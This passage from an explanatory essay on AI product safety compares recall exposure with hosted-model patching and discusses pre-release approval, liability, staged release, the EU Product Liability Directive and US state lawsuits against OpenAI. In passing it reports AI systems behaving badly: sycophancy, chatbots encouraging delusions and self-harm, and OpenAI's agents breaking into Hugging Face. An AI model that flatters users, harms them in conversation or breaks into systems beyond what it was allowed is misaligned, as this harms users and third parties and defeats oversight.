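*U* is the number of users, *T* is the number of months until the fix, *c* is the share of products corrected, and *L* is how many more months people use the uncorrected products. The result is in user-months (one person using the faulty product for one month). For a hosted model, *c* can be the share of the problem that the patch removes.

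The figures in these examples are invented:

| | *U* | *T* | *c* | *L* | Exposure in user-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled product | 1 million | 36 | 0.3 | 24 | 52.8 million |
| Hosted model, complete fix | 500 million | 0.25 | 1 | Irrelevant | 125 million |
| Hosted model, partial fix | 500 million | 0.25 | 0.9 | 12 | 725 million |

The AI company with the complete fix acts 144 times as fast as the maker of the recalled product, but it has 500 times as many users, so its total exposure is 2.4 times as high. It would have to fix the model in about three days to match the recalled product's total exposure.

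If the patch removes only 90% of the problem and the rest lasts another year, exposure rises to 725 million user-months. Applying that patch on the first day would still leave 600 million, so in this case a better patch would reduce exposure far more than a faster one.

A model can have more exposure than a recalled product and still do less harm. Suppose the product seriously injures one person per million user-months, and the model with the complete fix seriously injures one per 10 million. The product would seriously injure about 53 people and the model about 12. The model would do more total harm only if its rate of harm per user-month were more than about 42% of the product's.

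The formula also assumes that everyone starts using the product on the first day. If the company sold the recalled product steadily over the three years, the average owner would have had it for 18 months before the recall, and the total would fall to 34.8 million.

### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

The formula gives the same weight to a month of annoyance as to a month of mortal danger. Patching a chatbot that encourages self-harm can't help a user who has already died. The formula also counts harms as separate events. If one faulty model helps someone attack a power grid, the first incident could be a disaster, with no smaller ones beforehand for the company to learn from.

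On the other side, it leaves out the benefits people lose when a company delays a release. Suppose a hazard analysis would certainly find the fault but delay the product by a month. The number of users doesn't affect whether the delay is worthwhile, because a more popular product does more good as well as more harm. Without the analysis, the average owner of the recalled product would face the hazard for 52.8 months, so the delay would be worthwhile if the monthly harm from the hazard were at least one fifty-third of the product's monthly benefit. Users of the hosted model would face the hazard for only a week, so the monthly harm would have to be at least four times the monthly benefit.

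This is a good reason to release hosted models quickly if their likely faults are mild. It is weaker for an update, because people can keep using the old version while they wait and miss only the improvement. Averages also don't show who gains and who loses, so a release could look worthwhile on average even if a few people died and millions only got slightly better recipes a month sooner.

Scale does lower the cost of the analysis per user. A $5 million analysis costs $5 for each owner of the recalled product but one cent for each of the hosted model's 500 million users. A developer with that many users therefore has little excuse for skipping analysis that it could do without delaying the release.

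### Should AI models need approval before release?

Some researchers want regulators to approve powerful AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's most useful lesson is about information. Because companies had to produce evidence, a field of expertise in judging medicines developed. AI has nothing comparable, and outsiders often can't tell which companies contributed to a product. An earlier AI Now memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, says documentation requirements would help even after release, because they would give authorities something to enforce.

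*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval for the most advanced models, gives several reasons why liability isn't enough. Researchers understand these models so poorly that victims would struggle to prove negligence. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company. And courts are unlikely to blame a developer that took the same precautions as its competitors, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers little reason to invent better ones.

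Critics of drug approval say that it is slow and expensive, and that patients suffer while they wait for useful medicines. Approval also depends on knowing what a product is for, which is hard to specify for a general chatbot. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that no advance assessment can reliably predict harms that appear only when people use a system, so governments should focus more on compensation and responsibility after harm occurs. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* favours inexpensive monitoring of AI medical devices, because some of their unpredictable behaviour appears only after deployment.

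In an article on medical devices, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024) also argues that AI should lead the FDA to shift its emphasis from approval towards surveillance after sale. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she calls for AI in general to eventually face both strict review before release and lawsuits afterwards, as drugs do. She argues that until regulators know enough to write good standards, lawsuits can deter carelessness and reveal the information regulators need.

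Sharkey would also let people sue the developer of a model if a product built on it hurts them. This would make it harder for AI developers and toy companies to rely on each other, as they seem to have done with the Kumma bear. But it isn't settled whether US courts will treat a chatbot's output as a product or a service. She thinks courts should count AI as a product because it can do harm on such a large scale.

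Ball doubts that lawsuits produce much information. Most are dismissed or settled, so no court establishes what happened, and the few that reach trial can end in very different awards for similar injuries. This is a serious problem for Sharkey's interim plan. A complaint can still alert the public to a hazard, but it gives only the victim's side.

### Rapid release and voluntary standards

AI companies argue that they learn from releasing their products. OpenAI releases models step by step and uses what it learns to improve the next one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". The US government has largely preferred voluntary measures, including its main framework for managing AI risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove rules that slow AI development.

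The case for relying on fixes after incidents is that real users find failures that testers miss, delaying release withholds benefits, and a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Ball adds that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress often underfunds them. The CPSC, a small agency that covers thousands of types of product, fits this description.

But when a company learns from its users, the users bear the risk, often without knowing it, and the company learns only what it looks for. Voluntary standards also depend heavily on who writes them, as Fisher-Price's influence over the inclined-sleeper standard showed.

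Ball proposes a middle way in which governments would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer and meet a higher standard of care. In return, certified developers couldn't be sued for harm caused by customers misusing their models. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

This scheme might adapt faster than a government agency. However, developers would join only if they feared lawsuits enough to want protection, so it depends on the liability system that Ball criticises. It could also lead to disputes over what counts as misuse. For example, a developer might call it misuse when a distressed teenager gets around a chatbot's safeguards by saying the conversation is a story, although a good hazard analysis would have foreseen this.

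### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release limits how many people face a hazard before anyone knows about it. Drug companies already test new drugs in stages. According to the AI Now Institute, a company must submit animal test data and a study design before it can test a drug on people. It then usually tries the drug on a few dozen volunteers first, followed by hundreds or thousands of patients. An AI developer could start with adult volunteers, move to 1% of its users, and expand further only if the model met limits set in advance. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest version.

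Suppose a new model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month. Releasing it to 1% of a developer's 500 million users for a month would seriously harm about 50 people. Releasing it to all of them and fixing it after a week would seriously harm about 1,250.

The smaller trial saves those people only if the developer notices the problem. If 5% of victims report the harm, the developer would receive two or three reports from the trial. It would also have to search conversations for the hazard and ask some users how they were doing, because ordinary satisfaction measures could miss the problem, as they did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. A one-month trial might also be too short to detect emotional dependence that takes half a year to develop.

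Staged release works poorly for open-weight models because people can keep and share the files from the first stage. A developer can offer a hosted version first and publish the files only after watching how people use it.

### Europe's new liability rules

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU will be able to claim compensation for harm from defective software much as they can for a defective kettle. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers. Victims have to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless.

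The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It would therefore cover someone who develops a psychiatric illness because of a defective companion chatbot, but not a lawyer who only loses money after citing a case that an AI invented.

Its treatment of updates fits hosted models well. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. It can't use that defence if the defect was caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that released a safe chatbot and later made it dangerous with an update would be liable for the dangerous version.

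The directive also says that a later improvement doesn't, by itself, prove that the old version was defective. Without this rule, developers might delay a patch for fear it would look like an admission of a defect. But courts can consider recalls and other safety measures as evidence, so some of that fear may remain.

People harmed by a chatbot often lack evidence because the developer holds the records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The same applies if the victim shows that a defect is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove, even with the developer's evidence.

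Developers still aren't liable if the state of scientific knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. They may use this defence often, since they can't fully explain how their models behave. It should fail for hazards that researchers had already described, such as sycophancy.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and courts may have to decide when an existing chatbot with a new model counts as a new product. Countries must also write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament.

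The directive compensates only individuals, and a developer isn't liable for a product it hasn't yet put on the market or into service. These gaps became more visible in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Commission had proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants them to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That act restricts developers but doesn't give victims compensation.

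### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued the company in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI released one model after another without enough safety testing.

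OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the states' claims are true.

These suits partly address harm that is spread too thinly for any one person to sue over, because a state can sue on behalf of all its residents. A state that alleges deception also generally doesn't have to prove that a particular reply injured a particular person. The same strategy won $942 million from Meta, enough to matter to a large company.

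But a company can avoid a charge of deception by promising less, without making its product safer. Private lawsuits deal with injuries more directly. On the same day the states filed their case, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them, in addition to a dozen earlier ones.

Both kinds of lawsuit are slow. ChatGPT had been available for almost four years when the eight states sued, and OpenAI had replaced its main model several times by then. A court may judge versions that nobody can still use, although a large award could change how the company tests its next version.
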